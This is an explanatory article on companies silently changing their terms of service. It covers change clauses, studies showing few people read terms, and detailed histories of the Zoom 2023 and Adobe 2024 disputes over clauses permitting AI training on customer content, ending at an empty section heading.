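# Silent changes to terms of service: the backlash, the law, and what they suggest about checking AI safety pledges

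## What is a silent change to terms of service, and why can companies make one?

Terms of service, also called terms of use, are the standard contract a company sets for using its product. They cover matters such as who may hold an account, what users may post, what the company may do with that material and how the two sides settle disputes. A privacy policy is a separate public document in which the company says what personal data it collects and what it does with that data. The company writes both documents without negotiating with users, publishes them on its website and replaces them from time to time.

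A silent change is an edit that a company publishes without telling the people affected that the text changed, or what changed. The practice predates the recent disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) that have drawn attention to it. In 2009, Plagiarism Today's *EFF Announces TOS Tracker*, a post about a tool from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a US digital rights group), described silent changes as standard practice at many sites. It warned that users often learned of a worrying change only after it had caused a problem.

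### How users accept terms, and what they accept

Websites obtain agreement to their terms in two main ways, which Smith (2016) defines following the legal scholars Robert Hillman and Jeffrey Rachlinski. In a browsewrap contract, a link to the terms appears somewhere on the page, and using the site counts as acceptance. A clickwrap contract requires the user to click through at least one step. Many sign-up pages use something in between, which lawyers call a sign-in wrap. These pages have a large "Sign up" button beside links to the documents and a line stating that anyone who presses the button agrees to them.

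Whichever design a site uses, its contract usually contains a unilateral change clause, which lets the company alter the contract without negotiating with the user. A user who accepts the present version therefore accepts future versions too. The agreement for Amazon Pay is typical. Amazon may modify it "at any time" by posting a new version on its site, and then "you will be deemed to accept the modification if you use the Site". Under this clause, someone who uses the service the next day has agreed to the new version even if they have never seen it.

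Such clauses are close to universal. *Sneak in Contracts* (Becher and Benoliel, 2021) examined 500 sign-in-wrap contracts from the most popular US websites that use them. Of these, 479 had a change clause, and 472 explicitly let the company change the terms on its own, according to Hila Keren's review of the study in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Only 5% to 6% of the companies with a clause promised to tell consumers that a change had occurred, and none promised to tell them what it was.

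In *Abuse of Contract*, Boyack (2025) found much the same in the terms of 100 companies across six sectors, including retail, finance and social media. All 100 reserved the power to change their terms. Eighty-five disclaimed any duty to give notice beyond updating the web page, while 15 promised notice of material changes. At 98, a customer who objected could only leave. The other two, AT&T and Verizon, let customers opt out of a materially adverse change by mailing a written notice, which Boyack attributes to telecommunications regulation. Both studies count what companies promise, and companies may do more than that, such as emailing customers about a change when their terms don't require it.

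These clauses have a practical justification, since a company with a hundred million users cannot renegotiate with each of them whenever it adds a feature or the law changes. Even Becher and Benoliel, who criticise the practice, think requiring consent to every change would cost too much, and they prefer rules that make changes more visible. Keren disagrees. She argues that companies have used change clauses to add class-action waivers, and that customers who can no longer sue together gain little from seeing the next change more clearly. US courts have mostly accepted posting changes on a website as adequate notice.

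Companies often use their power to change terms. Ireland and Beelen's *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* describes a collection of 861 versions of the terms of 50 platforms, dating from 1999 to 2025. The platforms revised their terms an average of 1.42 times a year. Some revisions kept nearly all of the earlier text, while others were major rewrites. The researchers had to rebuild this history from web archives because old versions tend to disappear from the live web.

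### Forms of notice, from weakest to strongest

Between a silent edit and a request for permission lie several intermediate forms of notice.

| Form of notice | What a user can learn from it | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New text at the same web address | Nothing, without an old copy to compare | The company treats the new terms as accepted |
| New "last updated" date | That something changed, for anyone who opens the page | The company treats the new terms as accepted |
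| Banner on the site or in the app | That something changed, at the next visit | The company treats the new terms as accepted |
| Email | That something changed, even without a visit | The company treats the new terms as accepted |
| Email that names the change | What changed | The company treats the new terms as accepted |
| Re-acceptance: a prompt to agree before going on | That the terms changed, and sometimes how | The user cannot go on using the product |
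| Separate opt-in consent | What the one change is | The change does not apply to that user |

The order is rough, because notice involves both information and choice. Users can't miss a re-acceptance prompt, but it may omit what changed, and those who decline must give up the product. An email that identifies the change gives users more information but doesn't request their agreement. A generic banner or email discloses that the terms changed, but not how.

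Open Terms Archive records successive versions of companies' terms. Its paper *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) classifies notice by how early it came, through which channel, and whether users could act on it. The paper covers 14 updates at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, nearly all from the second half of 2025. Six appeared only in the policy text, including YouTube's removal of colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances in October 2025. Facebook gave ten weeks' notice, by press release, email and in-app message, that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertising, but offered no way to opt out. When TikTok moved its US business into a separate entity in January 2026, it gave no advance notice and required users to accept new terms or lose the service. The researchers chose these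 cases for variety, so six in 14 is not an estimate of how often platforms make changes without announcing them.

Opt-in consent is rarer but does occur. In May 2026 EFF, the group behind the 2009 tool, announced a revised privacy policy. It said that most of the edits were clarifications and that the one substantive change concerned a form of email tracking, which it made opt-in.

### Material and retroactive changes

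Whether a company should notify users of a change usually depends on whether the change is material, meaning important enough to affect what a user would decide. A change is retroactive if the company applies a new term to data or content that users provided under the old one.

An invented example shows the difference between a material change and a retroactive one. A photo storage service states in its privacy policy, "We do not share your photos." Over three years, Maria uploads 3,000 family pictures. The company then replaces that sentence with one that allows it to share photos with business partners. The change is material because a person deciding where to store family pictures would want to know about it. A new postal address in the same policy would not be material. The change is also retroactive if the company applies it to the pictures Maria has already uploaded. She could avoid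 a change that covered only later uploads by no longer uploading, but she uploaded the existing pictures under the old promise, and closing her account will not recall any copies that partners already hold.

The edit does not prove that the company shared any photos. The company might change the sentence and never share any, or it might have been sharing them for a year before a lawyer noticed the old promise. Separate evidence is needed for what the text said, what the company did, what notice it gave and what its critics feared.

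### Why AI training raised the stakes

AI training means using data to adjust an AI model so that it performs better. It gave companies a new use for the years of photographs, documents, messages and recorded calls that customers had supplied for other reasons. A company has to find outside data and perhaps pay for it. For data already on its servers, the main obstacle may be the wording of its terms, which it can rewrite on its own. If Maria deletes a photo after a company has trained a model on it, the deletion does not by itself remove the photo's influence on the model.

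In a 2018 report, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warned that training data might include information people had agreed to provide in one context without expecting anyone to use it to develop new algorithms. The reporter Aaron Sankin cited the warning in the news outlet The Markup in August 2023.

Sometimes the existing wording may already be broad enough to cover AI training. A hosting service needs permission to copy a user's files to its servers, resize them and show them to other people, so its terms include a licence to the user's content, often a broad one. Training also begins with copying files, so a licence to copy, modify and use content can be read as covering it, even if the drafters had only hosting in mind. Jesse Woo, a data engineer at The Markup and former privacy lawyer, told Sankin that permission to copy and use content was standard in such agreements. He also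 pointed to the video-conferencing service Webex, whose policy permitted it to monitor content as needed to "support or improve" its services. That wording sounds milder than an explicit mention of AI, but Woo thought it could probably cover training too. The disputes over Zoom's terms in 2023 and Adobe's in 2024 both arose because a licence could permit more than users thought they had agreed to.

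### Whether people read terms

Few people read terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) used records of which pages 48,154 monthly visitors opened, and for how long, on the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. One or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study tested whether there is an "informed minority" of buyers who compare contracts. Some economists have argued that if such a minority exists, and sellers cannot tell its members from other buyers, competition for their business should produce decent terms for everybody.

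A minority that small has little commercial influence. In a 2009 working paper with an earlier, smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues estimated that a seller would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer even one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support. They thought this would probably hold with ten times as many readers, and perhaps with a hundred times as many. Concern for reputation could still restrain a seller, so they did not conclude that software licences must be unfair.

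The software shoppers had to look for the licence, but in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) put the documents in front of people. The researchers asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Seventy-four percent used a quick-join option that skipped the privacy policy, which would take about half an hour to read. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had planted clauses in the terms that let NameDrop share data with the US National Security Agency and take the user's first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

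Age made little difference. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a repeat of the study with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". The researchers had told this group that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, which may have made the documents seem less important than a real service's.

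Better presentation helps somewhat. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) tested six formats of a children's learning site's privacy policy on 293 parents, who each reviewed one format and then answered six questions about the policy. Parents who saw plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it, and 17.4% passed, which required at least five correct answers. With a timed slideshow, the median time was 70 seconds and 41.7% passed. Three of the formats let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed in these formats consented. People are also poor judges of their own attention. *Designing for Understanding* (Xiao, Wu and Jo, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 48 participants, mostly students, found that a policy's layout changed how people looked at it but didn't clearly improve comprehension, and that participants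 rated their own carefulness about the same in every layout.

Terms of service and privacy policies are so long that it is reasonable to skip them. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, calculated that reading both takes an hour or more at 57 of 70 digital services. Applied Social Media Lab's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) cites a 2008 estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website an average American visits would take about 40 minutes a day for a year.

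Keeping up with revisions would add to that. At the average rate Ireland and Beelen report, a person with accounts on all 50 platforms in their study would face about 71 new versions of terms a year. The average length in 2025 was 10,562 words, which takes about 42 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading every new version would therefore take roughly 50 hours a year, not counting privacy policies.

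Even those 50 hours would not be enough to spot the edits, because the new version does not mark them and a reader would need a saved copy of the old one to find them. The experiments all tested people's first encounter with a text, so they do not directly measure how many would catch a later change, but there is little reason to expect the number to be higher. In the NameDrop study, participants who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read terms both at sign-up and when they changed.

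Public scrutiny does not require most users to read the terms, however. One person who notices an edit and has an audience can alert everyone else, and the threat to a company's reputation can then supply some of the pressure that the informed minority cannot. But this can take months. Zoom's terms had mentioned AI since March 2023, Sankin noted, but drew wide attention only in August. Becher and Benoliel argue that when courts enforce covert changes, consumer watchdogs find it harder to discover risky terms and put pressure on the companies behind them.

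## What did Zoom change in 2023, and what did the outcry achieve?

At the end of March 2023, Zoom rewrote the data section of its terms of service. The new text let the company use customers' content and usage data for AI. Few people noticed until 6 August, when the technology site Stack Diary published an article about the change. Zoom amended the terms the next day and again on 11 August, when it added a statement that it does not train AI models on customers' audio, video, chat and similar content.

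### Dating the change

Several early reports gave the wrong date for Zoom's AI clauses. CNBC wrote that they came in an update effective on 27 July 2023. Peters also gave July at first in *Zoom says its new AI tools aren't stealing ownership of your content*, a report for The Verge, then corrected it to March. A client alert from the law firm Lewis Brisbois, *Zoom's Updated Terms of Service Signal Change in AI Data Usage Practices* (2023), contains both dates. The confusion probably arose because Zoom prints an effective date at the top of its terms. On 6 August that date was 27 July, but it applied to the latest version of the whole document, not to the AI clauses.

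Archived copies show that the clauses were older. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found the AI wording in a copy saved on 2 April 2023 but not in one from 1 December 2022, and concluded that Zoom had most likely added it on 31 March. The blog FunnyMonkey also traced it to the 31 March version. Full Fact's *Can Zoom use your meetings to train AI?* (2023) describes a copy saved on 31 March without the AI wording, but Zoom could have published the new text later that day. Zoom dates the change to March.

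In a later blog post about the terms, Zoom acknowledged the March revision but did not mention notifying users. Engadget's *Zoom reverses policy that allowed it to train AI on customer data* reports that the changes arrived "without fanfare". On that evidence, the change was silent, and it became news about 18 weeks later.

### From the article to the final terms

In the Stack Diary article, *Zoom's updated Terms of Service permit training AI on user content* (2023), the site's lead editor, Alex Ivanovs, pointed out that neither section 10.2 nor section 10.4 offered an opt-out. The story spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and on Twitter, where the Harvard anthropologist Gabriella Coleman shared it with 48,000 followers. Late that Sunday, according to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback on using calls* (2023), Zoom's chief operating officer, Aparna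 Bawa, was answering angry users on Hacker News. Bawa wrote that customers decided whether to turn on Zoom's generative AI features and, separately, whether to share content for product improvement. Ivanovs replied in an update that this did not address section 10.4, under which the licence did not depend on any such decision.

On Monday 7 August Zoom's chief product officer, Smita Hashim, published a blog post explaining the terms, in which she wrote that Zoom did not train AI models on audio, video or chat "without customer consent". Zoom had not yet changed the terms, and criticism continued. Later that day the company added a sentence to section 10.4 with much the same restriction. Peters had reported the addition by 4:46 p.m. Eastern time that day, though Full Fact could date it only to 7 or 8 August.

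The chief executive, Eric Yuan, explained the March revision in a LinkedIn post on 8 August: "We had a process failure internally that we will fix." He seems to have extended the statement afterwards, since a copy kept by Washington State University (2023) is dated 9 August and includes a passage that refers back to the 8 August post. In that passage, Yuan went further than the sentence in the terms. He promised that Zoom would never train its AI on customers' communications, with no exception for those who consented, and that it would change its general terms, its free-trial terms and the product to match.

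Zoom published the new general terms on Friday 11 August, and its *Free Trial Terms of Service* (2023) carry the same effective date. The free-trial terms mattered because Zoom was offering its two generative AI features, which summarised meetings and drafted chat messages, on a free trial. Zoom also revised the notices people saw inside the product.

By then the dispute had begun to hurt Zoom's business. The investigative news outlet Bellingcat had announced plans to stop using Zoom for video calls, Sankin reported, and the president of the messaging app Signal had used the dispute to advertise Signal's own video calls.

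### How the two clauses changed

The terms separate two kinds of data. Customer content is what people create or provide, such as video, chat messages, files and transcripts. Service generated data is information that Zoom collects or produces from people's use of the product, such as which features they use and diagnostic reports from their devices. The section numbers changed on 11 August, so the table is organized by the subject of each clause.

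| Data | From about 31 March | From 7 August | From 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer content (section 10.4, then 10.2) | Broad licence whose purposes include machine learning and AI | Same licence, but no training of Zoom's models on audio, video or chat without consent | Licence limited to five uses; no training of Zoom's or other companies' models on communications |
| Service generated data (section 10.2, then 10.5) | Zoom owns it and may use it for any lawful purpose, including AI training | No change | Zoom owns it; no list of purposes and no bar on AI training |

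Section 10.4 caused the more serious concern. Under it, customers granted Zoom a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" to their content. The licence covered whatever Zoom needed to do to provide the service, which is the usual reason for such a clause, but it also covered other purposes, including marketing, product development, machine learning, AI, training and testing. Experts told the Associated Press that this wording could have let Zoom use the content for AI without further permission (Goldin, 2023, *FACT FOCUS*).

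In section 10.2, customers agreed that Zoom owned the service generated data and could use it for any lawful purpose, including "training and tuning of algorithms and models". The terms didn't clearly separate this data from customer content. Its definition included "similar content or data", and customers agreed that Zoom could compile it "based on Customer Content". A count of meetings per day is clearly service generated data, but a set of topics extracted from a meeting transcript might not be.

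The most widely shared accusation merged the two clauses. A viral tweet claimed that users had to let AI train on all their data, including private conversations, "unconditionally and irrevocably, with no opt out". Its screenshot, which Truth or Fiction confirmed was genuine, showed section 10.2. There, "unconditionally and irrevocably" describes how users hand over any rights they might have in service generated data, not a licence to their conversations. Ivanovs' article also merged the clauses when it moved from the AI wording in section 10.2 to the conclusion that Zoom could train on customer content. That conclusion was a fair reading of the contract, but it depended on section 10.4.

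The sentence Zoom added on 7 August left the whole licence in place but made an exception to it. Zoom could no longer train "our artificial intelligence models" on "audio, video or chat Customer Content" without the customer's consent. Files and documents were customer content too, but the exception did not list them. It also did not cover training other companies' models, although Hashim had ruled that out in the blog post. Zoom could still use service generated data for AI training.

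The sentence also left "consent" undefined. David Brody of the US-based Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told The Record that consent can sometimes mean no more than agreeing to the terms of service. In practice, Zoom asked the account owner for consent. Gizmodo's *Zoom Contradicts Its Own Policy About Training AI on Your Data* describes a data-sharing box that was already ticked when an account owner turned on the AI features. Everyone else in the meeting saw a notice with two buttons, "Got it" and "Leave Meeting". Katharine Trendacosta of EFF asked Goldin how employees could be said to consent when their boss had called the meeting and required Zoom.

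Zoom dealt with this on 11 August by removing the consent exception. Under section 10.2 of its *Terms of Service* (2023), the company does not use audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments "or other communications-like Customer Content" to train its own or third parties' AI models. Zoom also cut machine learning, AI, marketing and product development from the purposes of the licence. Five permitted uses remain: providing the service, following the company's privacy statement, acting on the customer's authorisation, obeying the law, and legal, safety or security purposes. The licence is still perpetual and transferable.

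Users gained less on service generated data. Zoom narrowed the definition to "similar data" and dropped the phrase about compiling it from customer content, which made the boundary between the two clearer. It also deleted the reference to AI training. But section 10.5 still gives Zoom "all rights, title, and interest" in this data, and an owner does not normally need a contract to list what it may do with its own property. The deletion made the clause less alarming but did not clearly remove Zoom's permission to train AI on the data. Jesse Woo, the former privacy lawyer whom Sankin interviewed, had said Zoom would have been smarter to use more cautious language from the start. An outcry over explicit wording can lead a company to make its terms vaguer as well as narrower.

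These changes did not affect every Zoom customer. Zoom (2023) said in its blog post, as edited on 11 August, that the online terms did not cover customers who bought directly from the company, including large businesses, schools and healthcare providers with their own contracts. Washington State University, for example, told its staff that a separate agreement protected its data and that the university had not turned on the generative AI features.

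### What the terms permitted and what Zoom did

Section 10.4 allowed Zoom to train on content, but that does not show that it did, and Zoom maintained throughout the dispute that it had not. Yuan wrote that several customers had agreed to share content through the free trial but that Zoom had not used any of it to train its models. A spokesperson told Full Fact in September that this had also been true under the earlier terms. Zoom said the two AI features relied on data it had bought, created or taken from the public domain.

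All of this evidence comes from Zoom, whose statements were not perfectly consistent. On 7 August Hashim described a consent process for training models on customer content and wrote that shared content was "used solely to improve the performance and accuracy of these AI services", from which a reader could reasonably have concluded that such training was under way. Yuan later said that Zoom had used none of the content, which is compatible with Hashim's statement only if Hashim was describing what the consent process allowed rather than what Zoom had done. Zoom also told participants, in the product notice that Gizmodo saw, that the account owner might let it use their inputs for "model training". Zoom had therefore built a way to collect content for training, whether or not it had started to use it.

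The reasons for the March revision are also unclear. In the original version of the blog post, Zoom said the revision was meant to be more transparent about how it used data and who owned it. Zoom said Section 10.4 was there to prevent disputes over rights when it recorded a meeting or scanned webinar invitations for spam. The scanning uses machine learning on customer content but does not necessarily train a model on it, which could explain why the licence mentioned "machine learning" but not why it also listed "artificial intelligence" and "training". Yuan called the revision a process failure, which suggests a mistake rather than a deliberate effort at transparency, but he did not say which process had failed.

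FunnyMonkey asked whether the new terms marked a change in Zoom's use of data or described an existing practice. The timing suggests a third possibility, that Zoom may have secured a broad permission before it needed one. Zoom introduced its generative AI features under the name Zoom IQ in March, the month of the revision, and the free trial of the two disputed features had been running for about two months by August. Securing permission early would also fit the wording of section 10.4 and Zoom's denial that it had trained on content.

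Fact-checkers also had to distinguish what the terms allowed from what Zoom did, and the right verdict on the viral tweet depended on which version of the terms they used. Goldin rated the claim inaccurate "at least now that Zoom has added language". In September, Full Fact found that the tweet did not match the terms then in force, but acknowledged that the earlier ones had appeared to allow AI use of both kinds of data. Neither verdict shows that people who objected on 6 August had misread section 10.4.

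### Blog posts, contracts and the earlier FTC order

Critics did not accept Hashim's post as an answer. The blog FunnyMonkey argued on 7 August that showing users a consent screen was "not the same as guaranteeing user rights", because a company can redesign a screen without notice while the contract stays just as broad. It proposed adding sentences to the terms to make sharing opt-in. The intellectual property firm Knobbe Martens similarly observed that nothing in the general terms made the licence optional or conditional on opting in, whatever Zoom had written elsewhere.

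The wording of the contract affected what customers could do if Zoom broke its word. Woo thought that under the March terms Zoom could have trained on user data without asking and faced essentially no legal risk, only damage to its reputation. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Goldin that once Zoom had added the sentence of 7 August, training on calls without consent would have breached its own terms and exposed it to litigation. Even then, customers had limited recourse, because the same terms require them to take certain claims to arbitration and bar them from bringing class actions.

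A false blog post would still have carried legal risk for Zoom, because the company was already under a consent order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. A consent order is a binding settlement reached without a court ruling on the law. In November 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipients can read a message, while keeping keys that could have let it access meetings. Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in January 2021.

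Part I of the FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Zoom from misrepresenting "in any manner, expressly or by implication" how it collects or uses personal information, which includes audio and video from meetings, chat transcripts and shared documents. The wording doesn't limit the ban to contracts, and the FTC had cited Zoom's blog posts in its original case about encryption. If Zoom had been training models on calls in August 2023 while Hashim and Yuan denied it, the FTC could have sought civil penalties. The maximum was $43,280 per violation when the FTC announced the settlement.

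The order therefore gave Zoom's public denials more weight than its critics acknowledged. It did less to limit the permission itself. A ban on misrepresentation does not stop a company from training on customer content if it describes the practice truthfully, or require it to hold a vote or prompt users before rewriting its terms. The FTC turned to such quiet rewrites in 2024. Detecting a false denial would also have required evidence from inside Zoom. The order provides for independent assessments every two years for 20 years, but these examine the company's information security programme, not its statements about AI.

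In *Zoom Can Spy on Your Calls and Use the Conversation*, published on 15 August, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) argued that the arrangement depended too much on Zoom's goodwill, because terms of service can change at any time and "Zoom can renege on its promise at any time". He wrote that the terms still permitted training on video calls, although Zoom had removed that permission four days earlier. His remark that there are "no rules" also overlooks the FTC order. He was right that Zoom could change the terms, and putting the promise into the contract did not remove that power. Woo made the same point about the sentence of 7 August, and it applies equally to the text of 11 August.

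Section 15.1 of Zoom's *Terms of Service* is still a standard unilateral change clause, under which continued use counts as acceptance. Zoom "may" notify users in some instances, but otherwise advises them to check the page regularly and save the latest version. Section 15.2 lets Zoom change its other statements and policies "with or without notice". These appear to include the privacy statement that defines one of the five permitted uses of customer content.

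Yuan's promise also went further than the contract. He wrote that Zoom would never train its AI on customers' communications, whereas the terms are in the present tense: Zoom "does not use" this content for training. A customer could argue that this wording implies a commitment about the future, but it contains no promise to continue the practice or to ask before ending it.

### The terms in 2026

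Zoom has kept the sentence so far. The terms it filed with a UK government procurement marketplace in January 2026 have the same section 10 and an effective date of 11 August 2023. *Zoom Will Not Use Content to Train AI Models* (2026), an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the sentence still in place in July. ConductAtlas checked the document again on 7 August 2026 and found no substantive change.

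There is one conflicting record, from May 2026, in which ConductAtlas reported that Zoom had a licence to train its own and other companies' AI models on customer content. Section 10 of the January copy contains no such licence, and it would contradict the sentence that ConductAtlas recorded two months later. The May entry is probably an error, and anyone who relied on it alone would have concluded that Zoom had broken its promise.

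The effective date is not a reliable guide either. In August 2023 the terms named the company as Zoom Video Communications, Inc. The January 2026 copy uses Zoom Communications, Inc., a name the company adopted in late 2024, but still gives 11 August 2023 as the effective date. Zoom had therefore edited the document without updating the date. The new name makes no difference to anyone's data, but a user who checked only the date would not have known that the text had changed.

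## Why did Adobe's 2024 terms cause a backlash?

Adobe sells Photoshop and other software for designers, photographers and film-makers, mostly through its Creative Cloud subscription. It edited its terms of use in February 2024, and in June it required many customers to accept them before they could keep using the software. Some concluded that Adobe was claiming the right to look through their files, own their work or train its AI on it. The edit was small and most of the wording they objected to was years old, but that wording was broad, and not all of their fears were mistaken.

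### From the February edit to the June rewrite

Adobe edited its terms on 17 February 2024, according to *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* (Thacker, 2024). Most users did not notice until early June, when Adobe required what it called a "routine re-acceptance" of the terms. The technology news site VentureBeat reproduced the prompt, which listed three changes. Adobe had "clarified that we may access your content through both automated and manual methods", modified its right to delete content in inactive accounts, and cut the period for settling disputes informally from 60 days to 30. Users who closed the prompt could not keep using Adobe's apps.

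Users could not easily question the terms either. The concept artist Sam Santala pointed out that users had to accept the terms before they could raise a support request, according to *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* (2024), a blog post that collected reactions over two weeks. Some reported that they couldn't even uninstall the software. The prompt especially worried people who had signed agreements to keep clients' files confidential, such as designers working on logos for unannounced games. On 7 June, Sasha Yanshin announced on X that he had cancelled his Adobe licence over the "new terms".

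Adobe at first told reporters that the policy had "been in place for many years" and that it had only added clarifying examples. On 6 June it published a blog post with a marked-up text showing the February changes. Adobe said it wanted to be clearer about its moderation, which now involved more human review. It also assured customers that it did not train Firefly, its family of generative AI models, on their content and would never assume ownership of their work. According to TechSpot, Yanshin replied that he did not care about blog posts, since only the terms counted legally.

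Four days later Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, and Dana Rao, its general counsel, promised a rewrite by 18 June. They conceded that Adobe "should have modernized our Terms of Use sooner". Adobe met the deadline, but when Thacker looked two days later, most of the 500 or more replies to its announcement on X were negative. Some thought the rewrite had come too late, and others did not believe the company. The US government's June 2024 lawsuit against Adobe concerned subscription cancellation, not these terms.

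### What Adobe changed in February

Section 2.2 of the terms covers Adobe's access to users' content. The September 2022 version, preserved in *Adobe General Terms of Use* (2023), began "We will only access, view, or listen to your Content" and allowed this in "limited ways, and only as permitted by law". The February version changed the opening to "We may access, view, or listen to your Content" and added "through both automated and manual methods", but kept both limits. Adobe's examples of when it might need access, such as support requests, security problems and enforcement of the terms, stayed the same.

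Section 4.1 of Adobe's terms already let the company screen uploads for illegal or abusive material. In February 2024, Adobe added the words "including manual review" and replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material". The Stack's *Adobe joins Microsoft in admitting it's now basically spyware* (2024) compared the old and new terms and, despite its headline, called the updates "notable but minimal".

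The edit turned a sentence that read as a restriction into one that read as a permission. It probably had little legal effect, because the earlier version already let Adobe "view" and "listen to" content and use outside vendors to screen it. Adobe's practices may have changed more than its legal rights did. Adobe told Creative Bloq that nothing in its policy had changed, which could be true even if more of its staff were now looking at files.

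Much of the other wording that alarmed people predated the 2024 terms. The table compares four versions, starting with Adobe's own copy of its June 2018 text (Adobe, 2018).

| Wording | Earliest of the four versions to contain it |
|---|---|
| Adobe may analyse content using machine learning | June 2018 |
| Adobe may screen uploads for illegal or abusive material | June 2018 |
| Users license Adobe to reproduce, display, distribute and modify content | June 2018 |
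| "Content" includes what users create with the software | April 2020 |
| Adobe is not responsible if business users breach certain other agreements | April 2020 |
| The licence includes creating derivative works | September 2022 |
| Adobe may access content by "automated and manual methods" | February 2024 |
| Screening may include "manual review" | February 2024 |

Earlier edits had arguably expanded Adobe's rights more than the February one did. In 2018 the licence applied only "as needed in response to user driven actions", such as storing or sharing a file. The 2020 version lacked that condition. Users could also revoke the licence by removing their content from the service, until the September 2022 version replaced that right with a promise to stop making deleted content public within a reasonable time.

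### Inspection, ownership and AI training

The terms gave the most support to the fear that Adobe would inspect users' work. They defined content as anything people created with Adobe's software, including its desktop applications, and section 2.2 made no exception for files on a user's own computer. Adobe told reporters that it did not access, view or listen to locally stored files. An FAQ linked from the terms also limited Adobe's content analysis to material processed or stored on its servers, but *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* questioned whether the FAQ had any legal force. The concern about confidentiality was justified for files in Adobe's cloud, because screening could allow a human reviewer to see a client's unreleased work.

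Despite the fear about ownership, the terms let users keep "all rights and ownership" of their content, as they had since at least 2018. In a post of 7 June, reproduced in SlashGear's *Why Adobe's Terms Of Service Update Has Users Furious*, Yanshin quoted part of the licence and concluded that Adobe could do "whatever they want" with his work. He omitted the opening condition, "Solely for the purposes of operating or improving the Services and Software". In another post he called the licence irrevocable. That word was not in the licence, although Adobe had removed the express right to revoke it in 2022. The licence gave Adobe far less than ownership, but "improving" only loosely limited what the company could do with users' work.

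Adobe did not state in the terms that it would use customers' files to train Firefly, but it did not rule this out either. VentureBeat noted that the terms hardly mentioned AI, apart from the reference to machine learning and a clause that barred training AI models on Adobe's software. But Adobe could analyse content with machine learning "to improve our Services and Software", and Firefly was one of its services, so a worried reader could reasonably think the terms allowed Adobe to train Firefly on customers' files.

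In the 10 June statement, quoted in No Film School's *Adobe Updates its Terms of Use*, Adobe said it had never trained generative AI on customer content and had not been considering it. As with Zoom's denials, the evidence for this comes from the company.

### What the Firefly denial left open

Adobe's assurance of 6 June covered only Firefly and only "customer content", which did not include pictures that people sold through Adobe Stock, its image marketplace. Adobe had already used those pictures to train Firefly, which was what artists feared. Contributors receive a bonus payment for this but cannot opt out, and Thacker cites a VentureBeat report that Adobe did not ask for their explicit consent first. Artists who didn't sell work there might still have worried that their work would be used indirectly. Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024) reports that several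 artists had found images on Adobe Stock that referred to their work.

The denial also did not cover content analysis, in which Adobe automatically examines users' files to improve its products and make recommendations. Adobe does this by default with content on its servers. Users can opt out for standard services, but not when they use beta software or join the voluntary Adobe Photoshop Improvement Program. Some features also need to examine a file to work. Streaming Media's *Adobe and Editors' Content* quotes the FAQ's example of Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill, which still analyses content after a user opts out.

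Adobe could analyse content without training a generative model, for example to learn which file types are popular or to improve a tool that finds the edges of objects in photographs. But the terms described the technique only as "machine learning", so Adobe could have kept its promise about Firefly while training a different model on the same files. *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* therefore asked the company to state in the terms that it trained no models on customer content and that its automated systems did not analyse locally stored files.

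### What the June 2024 terms committed Adobe to

The new terms took effect on 18 June 2024. As preserved in *Adobe General Terms of Use* (2025) and described by Thacker, they contain these commitments:

- Adobe will not use local or cloud content to train generative AI models, except content that users submit to Adobe Stock. It may also train a custom model on a user's content if that user asks.
- Adobe does not scan or review files stored on a user's device. Its software still opens them so that the user can edit them.
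- A person may review cloud content in four situations: when the user asks, when the user has made it public, when someone or an automated system has flagged it as illegal or abusive, and when the user has joined a beta or product improvement programme.
- The main licence covers only cloud content, and only for operating the services on the user's behalf. Adobe may not use it to promote itself or to let others train generative AI.
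- A second licence covers internal analysis of how people use the products and of features of their files, such as file type. Users can opt out.
- Adobe will notify users of "any important changes" to the terms. Before, it had promised only to revise the date at the top and, in some cases, give additional notice.

Adobe put plain-English summaries beside many sections and stated that they were not binding, but the training pledge also appears in the binding text. The pledge covers every generative model, not just Firefly, and its wording, "We will not use", covers future use, which Zoom's "does not use" may not. It is still narrower than the 10 June statement, which promised that users' content would "never be used to train any generative AI tool" and made no exception for Adobe Stock in that sentence. The pledge also does not rule out training other kinds of model.

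The version of Adobe's terms dated 3 October 2025 keeps the training pledge, the list of situations for human review and both licences in the same words (Adobe, 2025). A comparison of archived copies from March and April shows that Adobe only removed one stray letter (*Adobe General Terms of Use*, 2026). A copy from August 2026 still contains the pledge.

Adobe can still amend the terms, and a user who rejects an amendment must stop using the products. Product-specific terms override the general ones where they conflict. Adobe has separate terms for its generative AI features, so anyone checking the pledge needs to read those and the general terms.

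### Telling a new term from an old one

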